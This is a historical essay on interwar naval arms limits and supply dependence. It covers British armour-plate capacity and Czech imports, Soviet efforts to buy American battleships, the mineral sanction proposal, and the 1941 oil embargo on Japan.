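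The Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, had a good reason to keep plant it barely used. If Britain's armour works had closed before the holiday ended, it would have had to rebuild them and train new workers while its rivals were already laying keels. Admiral Beatty, the head of the navy, doubted that ordinary shipyards could ever replace the specialist naval firms if those firms failed. The Japanese navy owned the Kure arsenal and could keep it open, whereas the Admiralty depended largely on private companies whose shareholders might prefer to close an unprofitable works.

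In November 1926, Charles Ammon, a Member of Parliament, told the Commons that Britain had five armour plants and that one of them could make all the plate needed for the permitted cruisers until 1931. He asked whether the Admiralty was persuading the manufacturers to keep their plants and technical staff until heavy shipbuilding could resume. William Bridgeman, the minister responsible for the navy, replied that the necessary steps "have been completed", according to Hansard (1926), the official record of debates.

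Eight days later another member, Ernest Thurtle, asked what the steps were. Bridgeman's answer, also in Hansard, was that every manufacturer had received a share of the armour orders, at prices that allowed for the higher cost of making small quantities. One plant could have done all the work more cheaply, so the Admiralty was in effect paying extra to keep the other four. (Ammon counted five plants and Postan three surviving firms. Later mergers and closures probably explain the difference.)

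According to Miller, the Admiralty asked in 1924 for a £5 million fund to provide work for private firms, but the Treasury cut the sum by two-thirds and refused to renew it. The arrangement began the following year, when Admiral Ernle Chatfield, who was in charge of naval procurement, agreed higher armour prices with the makers without telling the Treasury. The government's auditor found out a year later and the Treasury protested. The scheme collapsed after 1929, when the makers received £60,000 although the navy had ordered no armour that year. Chatfield's secrecy is a little odd, given that Bridgeman told Parliament about the higher prices in 1926.

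The Admiralty also worried about gun mountings. The Coventry Ordnance Works closed in 1925, which left Vickers as the only British firm able to make them. The Admiralty divided what little work there was on heavy-gun forgings among Vickers, Armstrong Whitworth and Beardmore. Vickers merged with Armstrong Whitworth soon afterwards, and Beardmore collapsed in 1930. Vickers was British and depended largely on Admiralty orders, so it had strong reason to supply the navy. A foreign firm in its position would have given another state a chokepoint over the Royal Navy.

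The United States also kept spare capacity to make armour. Its navy had built its own armour works at South Charleston, West Virginia, which stood idle for most of the years between the wars and reopened for the Second World War.

### The shortages of rearmament

Britain began to rebuild its armour industry in the early 1930s, when the Admiralty expected it might soon order battleships again. It subsidised new plant in several steelworks to make another 18,000 tons a year. This was not enough for the 1935 programme, which would have raised the navy's needs from about 22,000 tons of armour in 1936 to about 42,000 in 1939. The Admiralty arranged further extensions in June 1936 and again in 1938.

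Manawatu Standard's *New Battleships* (1936), a London dispatch in a New Zealand paper, reported in October that the British government was ordering 20,000 tons of armour for two battleships due to be laid down in January. The order was worth £6 million, or £300 a ton, and most of the work would go to the Sheffield area. At their late-1920s capacity, British works would have needed almost six years to make that much plate.

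Sheffield still had firms with experience in the trade. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* names four, Thomas Firth, John Brown, Cammell Laird and Hadfields, which between them had made armour plate, shells and gun forgings before the First World War. Even so, the expansion was slow. Postan records that the first extension, for 18,000 tons, was still not fully available at the end of 1937, and that some of the capacity approved in 1938 did not come into full use until well into the Second World War.

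British yards nevertheless started five battleships of the *King George V* class in 1937. Miller estimates that these ships were worth almost as much to the private naval firms as the whole naval programme from early 1922 to September 1931.

The main difficulty for British shipyards was a shortage of skilled workers, although Britain also had fewer slipways than in the 1920s and some yards had old equipment. The yards' labour force grew from about 100,000 in 1935 to about 140,000 in 1939, but naval and merchant orders grew faster, and other arms factories were also hiring skilled workers.

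Gun mountings delayed the battleships more than anything else. In 1936 the navy needed an estimated 5,325 tons of them, which would take all the existing capacity, and by 1939 it expected to need more than 11,000 tons. At the beginning of 1938 deliveries were at least three months late. Postan thinks the main cause was again a shortage of skilled labour, though new designs and competing demand for anti-aircraft guns for home defence also contributed. A battleship's last turret had to be in place about a year before the ship was finished, so a late mounting could delay its completion. Eventually the Admiralty had to reschedule its entire building programme around the mountings.

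Old factory space was of limited use without equipment. In 1937 Harold Brown, an official in charge of arms production, wanted to make mountings in vacant works on the River Clyde. According to the book version of Miller's *Planning and Profits*, Beardmore's empty yard at Dalmuir had lost its equipment before 1933 and would have needed a complete refit, and there was a long waiting list for the machine tools.

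Fire-control gear, the instruments for aiming the guns, also ran short. The number of firms making it rose from four in 1936 to twenty-eight by 1939, with nine times the capacity, yet the Admiralty still expected to get only about 35 per cent of the main anti-aircraft control items it needed for cruisers and battleships.

These delays let the Admiralty reduce its demand for armour, because a ship waiting for her mountings did not need all her plate at once. Postan writes that by 1939 potential armour capacity was well above this reduced need. He estimates that the plant available in mid-1938 could have increased production to about 62,000 tons a year in wartime, slightly more than in 1918.

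### The armour from Czechoslovakia

Around the time of the 1938 extensions, Britain bought more than 12,500 tons of armour from Czechoslovakia. Postan records that 10,000 tons had arrived by the outbreak of war. A Cabinet paper of 3 November 1938 seems to give a larger figure, with Admiralty orders of some 15,000 tons and a request for another 2,200. Some of those orders may have lapsed, or the two figures may count different things.

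Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, but Czech armour plate apparently kept reaching Britain. The last delivery seems to have arrived at the end of August, days before Britain and Germany went to war. Other Czech arms certainly arrived after the occupation. Auckland Star's *British Purchases?* (1939) reports an August statement by the Ministry of Supply that two private Czech firms had almost finished deliveries under some small British armament contracts, and that some of these deliveries had come after the occupation. The statement does not mention armour, but it makes late deliveries of armour more plausible.

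For more than five months, Germany could have cut off armour to its likely enemy, but it apparently did not. It may have wanted the foreign currency. The German authorities may also not have known the plate's purpose, since the Admiralty appears to have kept it quiet.

The plates were apparently between about 1.5 and 4.5 inches thick, too thin for the sides of a new British battleship, where the armour was more than a foot thick. They would have suited cruisers or the *Illustrious* class of aircraft carriers, which Britain started building in 1937. Each carrier had a 3-inch armoured deck that weighed 1,500 tons and hangar sides 4.5 inches thick, according to Armoured Carriers' *HMS Illustrious armoured aircraft carrier design*. Some of the Czech plate probably went into these carriers, which would have left British works freer to make thick plate for the battleships.

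This could reasonably be called dependence. Britain needed the plate sooner than it could make it, and in 1938 most other armour-makers were busy supplying their own countries' navies. Miller writes that in the 1920s the Admiralty could not, for political reasons, order a warship abroad. Its decision to buy armour abroad a decade later suggests that the need was real. If Czechoslovakia had refused to sell, some carriers or cruisers would probably have been late.

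A refusal would have had much less effect on the battleships. Mountings were the scarcest part, and armour was scarce only until the new plant started work. The whole Czech purchase was less than a third of what the Admiralty had expected to need in 1939 alone. Britain already knew how to make this kind of plate and was paying for the works to make more. It lacked capacity, largely because it had let the industry shrink to about 6 per cent of its 1918 size. By refusing to sell, a foreign supplier might have delayed some British ships by months, perhaps a year, but it could not have stopped Britain from building battleships.

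It also seems unlikely that anyone could have used this supply to enforce the naval limits, because Czechoslovakia was landlocked and not a party to them, and Britain was not relying on any other Washington power for armour.

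## When suppliers did refuse: Soviet battleships and Japanese oil

From 1936 to 1939 the Soviet Union tried to buy warships and battleship parts in the United States but got almost nothing. In the summer of 1941 Japan lost nearly all its imported oil. Both cases are still consistent with the claim that nobody could enforce the naval limits by refusing supplies. The Soviet Union lacked the industry that the Washington powers had, and Japan lost the fuel for its ships while its own factories kept making ship parts.

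### Whom the treaty's supply clauses could bind

Articles XV to XVIII of the Washington Treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), cover warships built for or transferred to other states. They limited what a party's yards could build for outsiders and required the party to report it. They also barred a party at war from using warships that its yards were building for another state, or had finished but not delivered. Britain had taken over two such ships in August 1914, both battleships built for the Ottoman Empire. Without this rule, a party could have evaded its treaty limit by building battleships for a friendly country and seizing them when war came. The ban on transferring warships to foreign navies also prevented parties from handing over ships that were due for scrapping.

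These rules bound five governments and, through them, the shipyards in their territory. A country outside the treaty was free to build battleships of any size, and firms in the five countries were free to sell it armour, guns and designs. But in the 1920s hardly any outsider was able to build one, because nearly all the yards capable of it were in the five countries, and the Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany. The parties had therefore come close to denying everyone else an oversized battleship, although they could not deny one to each other. An outsider could still order a ship of 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns, the most the parties allowed themselves.

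The articles lapsed with the rest of the treaty at the end of 1936. The 1936 London treaty kept a similar rule against building oversized ships within a party's jurisdiction, and the United States applied it to the Soviet Union in 1938.

### What the Soviet Union tried to buy

The Soviet plan of June 1936 was for eight battleships of 35,000 tons and sixteen of 26,000, according to Naval Gazing's *Soviet Battleships Part 1* (2019). No other country had such a large battleship programme. Soviet yards had not started a battleship since Tsarist times, and the largest warships they were building in the mid-1930s were cruisers of about 8,000 tons.

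That November the Soviet embassy in Washington asked for help in buying heavy armour. It wanted the Navy Department to let American steel companies negotiate with Amtorg, the official Soviet purchasing agency, and include technical specifications in the sale. In December an officer of the Carp Export and Import Corporation, a New York company acting for the Soviet government, asked whether it could legally export unassembled battleships. The company's president, Sam Carp, testified to a congressional committee. A press report of his testimony, Papers Past's *Soviet Warships* (1939), says that he claimed to be a brother-in-law of the Soviet premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, and that he was commissioned to buy a hundred million dollars' worth of battleships and other equipment.

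The State Department answered both requests in January 1937. The State Department's *List of Papers*, which summarises the correspondence, shows that it had no objection in principle and knew of no law in the way except the Espionage Act of 1917, which protected military secrets. In March it did object to two parts of a proposed contract between Carp and the Bethlehem Shipbuilding Corporation. One was the manufacture of 16-inch guns, and the other was the use of Navy facilities to test guns and armour. (The new London treaty still set a 14-inch limit at the time, which may explain the objection to the guns.)

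The Soviet Union also wanted to learn how to make the parts. Evening Star's *Battleship Construction* (1937), quoting the *New York Times*, reported in August that a Soviet commission was studying how Americans made guns and armour plate and had invited American technicians to help set up plants in Russia. The commission was negotiating for one 35,000-ton ship with nine 16-inch guns, with three more ships to follow. Two months later, according to Evening Post's *Russian Navy* (1937), Soviet agents had authority to spend 50 million dollars on turrets, armour plate, propelling machinery, 16-inch guns and other parts for immediate shipment. In June the chemical company du Pont had refused to sell Carp sample quantities of arms and munitions because it thought he only wanted to copy its trade secrets.

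Admiral William Leahy, then Acting Secretary of the Navy, told Joseph Green, who ran the State Department's Office of Arms and Munitions Control, that he doubted Bethlehem could make armour of the proper quality without the Navy's help. He was certain that it could not make 16-inch guns, because he thought only the Navy's own arsenals could make them in the United States at that time. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions Control*, Green's record of the call, also reports Leahy's statement that the Navy was not prepared to give Bethlehem the "active and prolonged cooperation" it would need, and that doing so would be contrary to government policy.

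His doubt about the armour is a little surprising, since Bethlehem was one of the country's three armour-makers. He may have been thinking of the specifications and firing tests, which the Navy provided. If he was right about the guns, the government could stop the sale of a complete armament without banning it, just by keeping its own gun factory out of the deal.

### Roosevelt's approval and the Navy's reluctance

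President Roosevelt favoured the sale. The State Department's *Index* to the published papers lists several documents under his favourable attitude to the Soviet purchases and several more under certain naval officers' alleged prejudice against them.

In December 1937 Carp's lawyer, Scott Ferris, told Green that a conversation between Roosevelt and the Soviet ambassador had greatly encouraged his clients. They now hoped to sign two contracts, one for a battleship built in the United States and one for plans, armament and materials to assemble another in the Soviet Union. Ferris had also heard that Charles Edison, the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, would call a meeting to end obstruction by naval officers. Green telephoned Leahy, who had not heard of the meeting.

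The naval architect William Francis Gibbs met the same confusion. When the Soviet side approached him in August 1937, he said he would not design a battleship for a foreign government unless his own government wanted him to. After getting a hint that it did, he drew up the plans and showed them to Edison and, at Edison's request, to Roosevelt. Leahy learned of this only in March 1938, when a State Department official asked him about it. Yost, in *Memorandum by the Assistant Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions*, noted "considerable crossing of wires in the Navy Department", though he thought the Navy had no objection to the sale itself.

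Gibbs still hesitated to sign. He told Green in April that no one had told him clearly enough that the sale was consistent with government policy. He also feared that junior officers who disliked the project would make trouble for him and the shipbuilders. He had tried to get Leahy to say that the ship would benefit the United States, but Leahy would say only that he did not object.

The firms and the officials gave different accounts of why nobody signed. In August 1937 Green told Ferris that the obstacle was Bethlehem's unwillingness, not any government objection. David Rosoff, the director of Amtorg, gathered from talks with Bethlehem, Gibbs and the Sperry Gyroscope Company that none of them could get a clear answer from the Navy. Green replied that the policy was perfectly clear and that the companies feared endless difficulty over a contract that would take two or three years to carry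 out. Henry Sutphen, a vice president of the Electric Boat Company, blamed Carp, telling Green that no shipbuilder trusted Carp or his associates and that Amtorg could have closed the contracts without great difficulty. In March 1938 Green suggested a meeting of all the companies and both departments to clear up the misunderstandings, but Carp declined until he had been to Moscow.

These explanations fit together fairly well. American shipbuilders and armour-makers depended on the US Navy for most of their warship work, so they had good reason to want more than a statement that the Navy did not object. Naval officers' coolness had much the same effect as a ban. Maddux (1976) concludes in *United States-Soviet Naval Relations in the 1930's* that a president needs the cooperation of subordinate officers to carry out a policy.

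The government did refuse outright to let an American yard build the ship Gibbs had designed. It was to be about 60,000 tons, which Leahy described as nearly twice the size of any warship afloat. Leahy saw no objection to building it, and thought the Navy might find it useful to take the ship over if an emergency arose during construction. The Washington Treaty had forbidden a party at war to do this, but it had lapsed. The parties to the 1936 treaty, however, were negotiating a new size limit. The State Department recommended 45,000 tons, with 16-inch guns, and wanted the same limit for the Soviet ship. Roosevelt agreed. In June 1938 the government told Gibbs that his design exceeded the treaty limits and could not be built in an American yard, though he was free to sell the plans to Carp.

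The American refusal to build an oversized battleship for the Soviet Union may be the nearest thing in the period to enforcing a naval limit by refusing supplies. The Soviet Union had agreed with Britain in 1937 to keep to the limits of the London treaty, and in 1938 it accepted the new limit of 45,000 tons. It still went on to design battleships of more than 58,000 tons, which its own industry could not finish. The United States objected only to the size and was still willing to let the Soviet Union have a ship of 45,000 tons.

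Gibbs's firm revised the design to fit the limit and sent a representative, C. S. Joyce, to Moscow. The Soviet government rejected the plans in December 1938. Joyce thought it had mainly wanted an American battleship as a model for 16-inch guns. Guns were still the difficulty in 1939. Carp asked that year whether Congress might widen a bill on military aid to Latin American governments so that the US government could sell naval guns and fire-control gear to "friendly nations". Green told him there was no possibility.

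By then a Soviet naval mission, planned at eight officers according to the State Department's record, was on its way to discuss destroyers. In May 1939 the Navy objected on secrecy grounds to releasing the first destroyer plans. In August it withdrew that objection for the main characteristics of a revised design. Carp's testimony suggests the ships would have gone to Russia without guns.

The outbreak of war in Europe ended the project. In a letter of 27 September, passed on in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to Gibbs and Cox, Inc*, the Navy reported that its own programme and the merchant shipbuilding programme would stretch American yards to the limit. In November Gibbs told Green that he only wanted to give the project "a decent burial".

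### Soviet armour, and what Italy and Germany sold

Soviet yards had already begun building battleships. They laid down the first, *Sovetsky Soyuz*, at Leningrad in July 1938, and three more over the next two years. Weapons and Warfare's *battleship project 23* (2015) puts the design at no less than 58,000 tons, with nine 16-inch guns.

Armour was probably the worst difficulty. The steelworks were supposed to deliver about 10,000 tons for the new battleships in 1939 but delivered about 1,800, and inspectors seem to have rejected more than half of that. The works could not make acceptable carburised plate much thicker than 9 inches, although the side armour had to be roughly 15 to 17 inches thick. For the thicker plates, the designers had to accept a simpler process without carburising, which gave weaker protection.

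Soviet factories did better with guns than with armour. They produced a 16-inch gun that worked, and the one on the test range near Leningrad later fired at the German army. So the Soviet Union could apparently do without the model that Joyce thought it wanted. Under the formula for scarce inputs, an American refusal to sell guns would have stopped few ships from being built as long as the Soviet Union had armour for hardly any. A refusal to sell armour, or to teach Soviet steelmakers how to make it, mattered much more.

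Other countries did sell to the Soviet Union. It sought help from several, and Naval Gazing describes only the Italians as particularly forthcoming. Italian firms prepared a battleship design, supplied machinery for cruisers and built a large destroyer, *Tashkent*, at Livorno. Soviet designers also used the Italian Pugliese system of underwater protection in some of their early battleship studies. After the pact of August 1939, Germany sold the Soviet Union the unfinished heavy cruiser *Lützow*, which arrived at Leningrad in 1940 with only half her main guns. The Soviet navy also ordered 15-inch guns and mountings from Krupp for a class of battlecruisers, but Germany invaded in June 1941 before delivering them.

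*Sovetsky Soyuz* was only about a fifth complete at the time of the invasion. The Soviet government soon stopped work on her and never finished a battleship. This failure was partly due to the Stalinist purges, which removed designers and naval leaders one after another, and to Stalin's habit of throwing out months of design work.

It is hard to know how many more ships the Soviet Union would have completed without the American reluctance. If Bethlehem had signed in 1937, the Soviet Union might have had one battleship by about 1941, perhaps without guns. A steady supply of American armour might have brought a few others closer to completion. It could not have produced a fleet of more than twenty, because the mountings, turbines and slipways were also behind. Still, the Soviet Union could not make thick armour in time, so a foreign supplier had real power over its programme that it would not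 have had over Britain's or Japan's.

### Raw materials and the mineral sanction

Even countries that made their own armour needed foreign materials. Armour steel contained nickel and chromium, and in the 1930s Canada mined more than four-fifths of the world's nickel. The United States imported nearly all its nickel, chromium and tin. Germany relied on Swedish iron ore. Some countries also bought machine tools abroad, and most navies burned foreign oil. A group of states could perhaps have enforced the naval limits by withholding these supplies.

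The Kellogg Pact of 1928, in which most governments had renounced war, had no means of enforcement. Sir Thomas Holland, a former director of the Geological Survey of India, proposed that mineral-producing countries enforce the pact by refusing to export minerals to any state that broke it. He first set out the idea to the British Association in 1929 and developed it in a short book, *The Mineral Sanction as an Aid to International Security* (1935).

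He reasoned that industrial war consumes many different metals and that no country has all of them. Only the British Empire and the United States, he thought, could fight for long from their own resources, so an agreement between those two would cover most of the supply. Minerals suited the purpose better than food because a refusal would not starve civilians. They were also hard to replace, since a country cannot grow nickel or manganese if it has no ore. (China's recent controls on exports of rare earths depend on a similar concentration of supply.)

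Sceptics had several replies. A government planning a war could stockpile metal beforehand, and some alloying metals are easy to store because only small amounts are needed. Japan issued pure nickel coins from 1933, apparently in part as a reserve that it could later recall and melt down. Engineers could also find substitutes, as Japanese steelmakers did when they put copper into some of their thinner armour to save nickel. The scheme also needed the United States, which had stayed out of the League of Nations and whose policy in 1935 was to avoid foreign quarrels.

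The League partly tried the idea within months of the book's publication. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and from 18 November most League members refused to sell it a list of materials that included nickel, chromium, manganese, tin, iron ore and scrap. They left out oil, coal and steel, partly because countries outside the League could supply them. American oil exports to Italy rose. A committee of experts reported in February 1936 that a complete oil embargo would take effect in about three to three and a half months, but only if the United States also held its exports to their earlier level. Mussolini had signalled that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war, and Britain and France did not want to test the threat. Italy conquered Ethiopia by May, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

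Italy, still a party to the Washington Treaty, kept building two 15-inch-gun battleships, *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*, during the eight months when most of its usual suppliers sold it no nickel. It launched both in the summer of 1937. The League was not trying to stop the work, however, and Italian manufacturers may already have had enough nickel.

The historian Nicholas Mulder raises a more serious objection in *The Economic Weapon* (2022). He argues that the threat of such sanctions helped push Germany, Italy and Japan towards self-sufficiency, and towards seizing territory with the resources they lacked. A state that expects to be refused a raw material can try to make it or find another seller, as a state refused armour can. But ore and oil lie in particular places, so the state may also decide to seize those places.

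### Japan's dependence on imports

Japan could build the largest battleships in the world, but in the late 1930s its own wells produced only about 7 per cent of the oil it used. The table gives approximate American shares of Japanese imports; the 1940 figures are by value.

| Import | Year | From the United States | Next largest supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1940 | 77% | Dutch East Indies, 15% |
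| Iron and steel, including scrap | 1940 | 70% | China, 16% |
| Machinery | 1940 | 66% | Germany, 25% |
| Scrap iron | 1938 | 74% | |
| Copper | 1939 | 93% | |

Germany could not easily deliver machinery to Japan once the war had closed the sea route, and the Dutch government in exile sided with Britain. If the United States, the British Empire and the Dutch acted together, Japan could replace almost none of the oil.

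Losing American scrap would hurt Japan less than losing oil. Japanese steelworks melted about 2 million tons of American scrap a year at the peak, but they could use more ore and pig iron instead. Steel output was about 6.8 million tons in 1940 and about the same in 1941, the first full year without American scrap. Japan had no such substitute for oil. It had begun a large programme to make synthetic oil from coal in 1937, but the programme reached only a small fraction of its target.

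### How the United States cut off supplies in 1940 and 1941

For three years after Japan went to war in China in July 1937, the United States mostly protested and kept selling to Japan. The US government asked firms not to sell aircraft to countries that bombed civilians, but it had no general power to control exports in peacetime until Congress passed the Export Control Act in July 1940. The government then tightened the restrictions in stages.

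| Date | American step | What Japan could still do |
|---|---|---|
| January 1940 | Ended its commercial treaty with Japan | Go on trading, though Washington was now free to restrict it |
| July 1940 | Required licences for machine tools, aviation fuel and the best scrap, then stopped selling aviation fuel outside the western hemisphere | Buy petrol just below the octane limit and improve it |
| October 1940 | Stopped selling Japan scrap iron and steel of every grade | Draw on stocks and use more ore |
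| December 1940 to February 1941 | Extended licensing to iron ore, pig iron, finished steel, copper and nickel | Draw on stocks |
| June 1941 | Stopped oil exports from Atlantic and Gulf ports, except to Britain and the western hemisphere | Buy oil from California |
| 26 July 1941 | Froze Japanese money and property in the United States | Buy only if American officials released the money |
| 1 August 1941 | Cancelled existing oil licences, and let Japan apply for new ones for ordinary grades | Apply, without getting the money to pay |

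Japan used the time between these steps to look for other sources. From September 1940 it negotiated with the Dutch authorities in the East Indies for more than 3 million tons of oil a year. The oil companies offered a little over half as much, and Japan broke off the talks in June 1941. In July its troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of Malaya and the Indies. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, and the British and Dutch governments did the same within days.

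It is uncertain whether Roosevelt meant to cut off all the oil. In July he told his cabinet and the Japanese ambassador that he had allowed oil sales to continue because stopping them might drive Japan to attack the Indies. Irvine Anderson argued in a 1975 article on the embargo that Roosevelt intended Japan to go on getting some oil, but that the officials who controlled the frozen funds, including Dean Acheson of the State Department, never released any. By the time Roosevelt and his Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, realized this, a reversal would have looked like weakness. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), puts more weight on Roosevelt's purposes. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, and Heinrichs argues that Roosevelt wanted to keep Japan from attacking it from the east too. Edward S. Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) treats the freeze itself as the decisive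 measure, because a country without dollars could not buy much even with a licence.

In the Carp affair of 1937, officials had held back a sale that the president favoured, and in 1941 officials may have turned a partial restriction into a complete one.

### The oil embargo and the decision for war

Japan had stored oil for years in case its suppliers refused to sell. Estimates of its stocks at the end of 1941 range from about 43 million to 53 million barrels, most of it held by the navy. In October 1941 Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, warned that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour. That rate equals about 3.5 million tons a year, and the navy had not yet fought a fleet action.

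On 5 November 1941 Suzuki Teiichi, head of the government's Planning Board, gave the emperor and government and military leaders a forecast of the oil supply if Japan went to war and captured the East Indies. Nobutaka Ike translated the records of the conference in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). The table gives Suzuki's figures in millions of kilolitres, excluding a reserve of 1.5 million that he did not want to touch. A kilolitre is a little over six barrels.

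| Year of war | Stock at start | Made in Japan | From the East Indies | Used | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 0.7 |

Even with oil from the Indies, the forecast showed almost nothing left at the end of the second year. Without that oil, the same figures imply the stock would have run out after about eighteen months, or about twenty-two if Japan also used the reserve. Each month of talks reduced the stock, because the fleet was burning oil that Japan could not replace. The stock therefore gave Japan time to resist the embargo, but it also gave the navy a reason to fight before the oil ran down.

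Few historians doubt that the embargo affected the timing of the war. An Imperial Conference on 6 September, six weeks after the freeze, decided to complete preparations for war by late October, and the arguments there were largely about oil. Historians disagree about how much more the embargo explains. Japan's leaders had already resolved on 2 July to advance into southern Indochina even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the conflict back to army officers who had wanted a self-sufficient empire since the First World War. On this view, the embargo made Japan's dependence more pressing, but the officers were already determined to end it by conquest.

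The Japanese navy also faced a deadline unrelated to oil. In July 1940, Congress had voted to expand the American fleet enormously. Japanese planners expected their own strength to fall from about 70 per cent of the American level in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. They might have preferred to fight early even with enough oil. But the embargo gave everyone involved in the decision a reason not to wait, including those who thought Japan would probably lose a long war. Japan could regain the oil only by accepting American terms on China, which its army would not do.

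The embargo seems to have made war in 1941 much more likely without being enough to cause it on its own. It was extremely effective at denying Japan oil, because the suppliers held nearly all the oil and Japan could not make its own. But it failed to change Japanese policy, and Japan responded by attacking the suppliers.

### Why nobody used oil to enforce the naval limits

Japan depended on American oil throughout the treaty years, so a threat to withhold it might have been possible much earlier. In 1934 two of the largest foreign suppliers, Royal Dutch Shell and Standard-Vacuum, proposed withholding crude oil to put pressure on Japan over a new law that regulated the oil trade and required importers to keep six months' stock in the country. They could not do it alone, because independent Californian producers would have sold Japan the crude instead, and the US government was unwilling to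 stop them. American producers had more oil than they could sell at a good price, and no law yet gave the president authority to ban the exports.

Japan also broke no naval treaty by building *Yamato*, so there was no breach to punish. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington Treaty required, and it left lawfully at the end of 1936. It began the ship in November 1937, when no treaty limits still applied to it. American companies went on selling Japan oil for more than three and a half years afterwards.

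Even a complete oil embargo would have done little to slow Japan's shipyards. Oil fueled the ships but did not limit their construction, and the Kure arsenal kept building through the restrictions of 1940 and 1941. *Yamato* joined the fleet on 16 December 1941, more than four months after Japan lost its foreign oil and nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. To use oil as leverage against a new battleship, suppliers would have had to keep the whole Japanese navy short of fuel for as long as the dispute lasted, and risk it sailing for the Indies while it still had enough to get there.

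## What held the naval limits in place without denial

Japan's battleships had been free of treaty limits for five years when *Yamato* joined the fleet. For almost fifteen years before those limits ended, five navies had kept roughly to their limits on capital ships, although none could stop another from building. The usual explanation is that each expected the others to answer a breach by building ships of their own.

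### How a threat to build could protect a limit

In his speech opening the Washington conference on 12 November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, argued that one nation was as free to compete as another. He said each new ship would lead other countries to build rivals to it, and the race would continue for as long as they could afford it. The US Senate's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921) prints the speech with the American proposal.

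The same freedom could also protect an agreement. A navy that started a forbidden battleship had to wait three or four years before it could use the ship. If the other navies built just as fast, the cheat's lead would last only as long as they took to notice and start building. If they needed six months to notice and a year to get funding and finish a design, the cheat would be ahead for eighteen months. It would then face their new ships for the rest of its own ship's life, perhaps twenty years.

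At the treaty's ceilings Japan had 60 per cent of the American tonnage, while Japanese planners thought they needed 70 per cent to win in their home waters, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019). Two extra ships of 35,000 tons would have taken Japan to 73 per cent, above that threshold. To restore the old ratio, the United States would have had to add about 117,000 tons, or more than three ships. It could afford them more easily than Japan could afford two, but Congress would have had to agree to pay.

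Early warning also helped hold the limits in place. The treaty required each party to report promptly when it authorised a replacement ship and when it laid her keel. The American proposal would also have banned making any parts of hulls, engines or guns before a ship was authorised, but the signed treaty left this ban out. Without it, a party with a stock of finished gun mountings could have completed a battleship much sooner after laying her keel, leaving the others less time to respond.

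Small breaches mostly went unanswered. Naval Gazing acknowledges that Japan, Italy and Germany cheated extensively on the size of their ships, citing a "10,000-ton" cruiser that really displaced about 12,000 tons. Navy General Board, a naval-history website, notes that the democracies lacked the solid evidence to make accusations. Even with evidence, a government was unlikely to start a new ship just because a rival's cruiser was 2,000 tons too heavy. The threat to build more ships protected the limits on battleship numbers much better, since battleships were hard to hide.

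### American shipyards and the bargain of 1922

At the time of Hughes's speech, the United States was building fifteen capital ships. It had spent more than 330 million dollars on them, and some were more than 80 per cent complete. Japan was building five and had assembled material for two more. Britain had spent some money on four but had not laid them down.

President Warren Harding meant to use this lead. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first, but "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it" (Goldstein and Maurer, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, 1994).

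Harding said this in private, but foreign governments could see the ships on the slipways and judge for themselves. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) quotes two foreign officials. Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister, had little doubt that the Americans would outstrip Britain in a race. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief naval delegate, said Japan was "simply not up to it".

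Katō had already decided that Japan could not afford its planned fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Costlow quotes him telling colleagues that Japan would benefit from holding Britain and the United States to a ratio of 10:10:6. He expected the gap to be wider without a treaty, so he saw the ratio as a limit on American building, though many of his officers regarded it as a humiliation.

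After the war, Britain first cancelled three large battle cruisers in the hope that the United States would slow down too, but the Americans kept building. In the winter of 1920-21 the British government reluctantly decided that it would have to compete, and Winston Churchill, then a minister, wanted about four new capital ships a year for four or five years. This was an expensive threat for a country whose economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921. The Admiralty also projected that the United States could stay ahead.

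France's failure at the conference also suggests how much the ships under construction mattered. France asked for a battle fleet as large as Japan's, but had no big building programme to give up and could not afford to start one. It had to accept the same tonnage as Italy.

The dispute over the battleship *Mutsu* shows why American shipbuilding let the United States compete with Japan but not deny it ships. Hughes had put *Mutsu* on the list of ships for Japan to scrap. Japan hurried to finish her and insisted on keeping her, and the United States had no way to stop the work. Instead, the United States kept two more of its own unfinished ships, and Britain got permission to build two new ones. The ceilings also rose, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for the two larger navies and from 300,000 to 315,000 tons for Japan. Modern accounts that give the lower figures may be repeating Hughes's opening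 offer. In effect, the United States and Britain responded to Japan's extra ship by out-building Japan, by an amount agreed in advance.

The United States and Britain also had to make a concession to get Japan to accept the ratio. They promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. If Japan had bought its armour plate from them, they might have got the same ratio with a smaller concession. The promise gave Japan a further reason to keep the treaty, because the United States would be free to fortify Guam if the treaty ended.

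Harding could not be sure of carrying out his threat. Senator William Borah led strong congressional opposition to naval spending, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not believe that Japan or Britain would accept the proposal. Harding wanted an offer so generous that a refusal would persuade Congress to pay for the ships. The historian Roger Dingman concluded that domestic politics was the main reason for the proposal's form.

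Bruce Berkowitz went further in *Calculated Risks*, arguing that the treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have prevented a battleship race anyway. John Maurer, in his chapter of the book he edited with Goldstein, replies that most of those involved had expected any agreement to let the United States finish its programme. Maurer seems to be right about 1921, when all three governments were building or had decided to build. Berkowitz's argument fits the later 1920s better. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Congress authorised eight large cruisers but at first paid for only two. Since Congress was reluctant to pay even for ships that no treaty yet limited in number, it was unlikely to break a limit on battleships, whatever other navies threatened.

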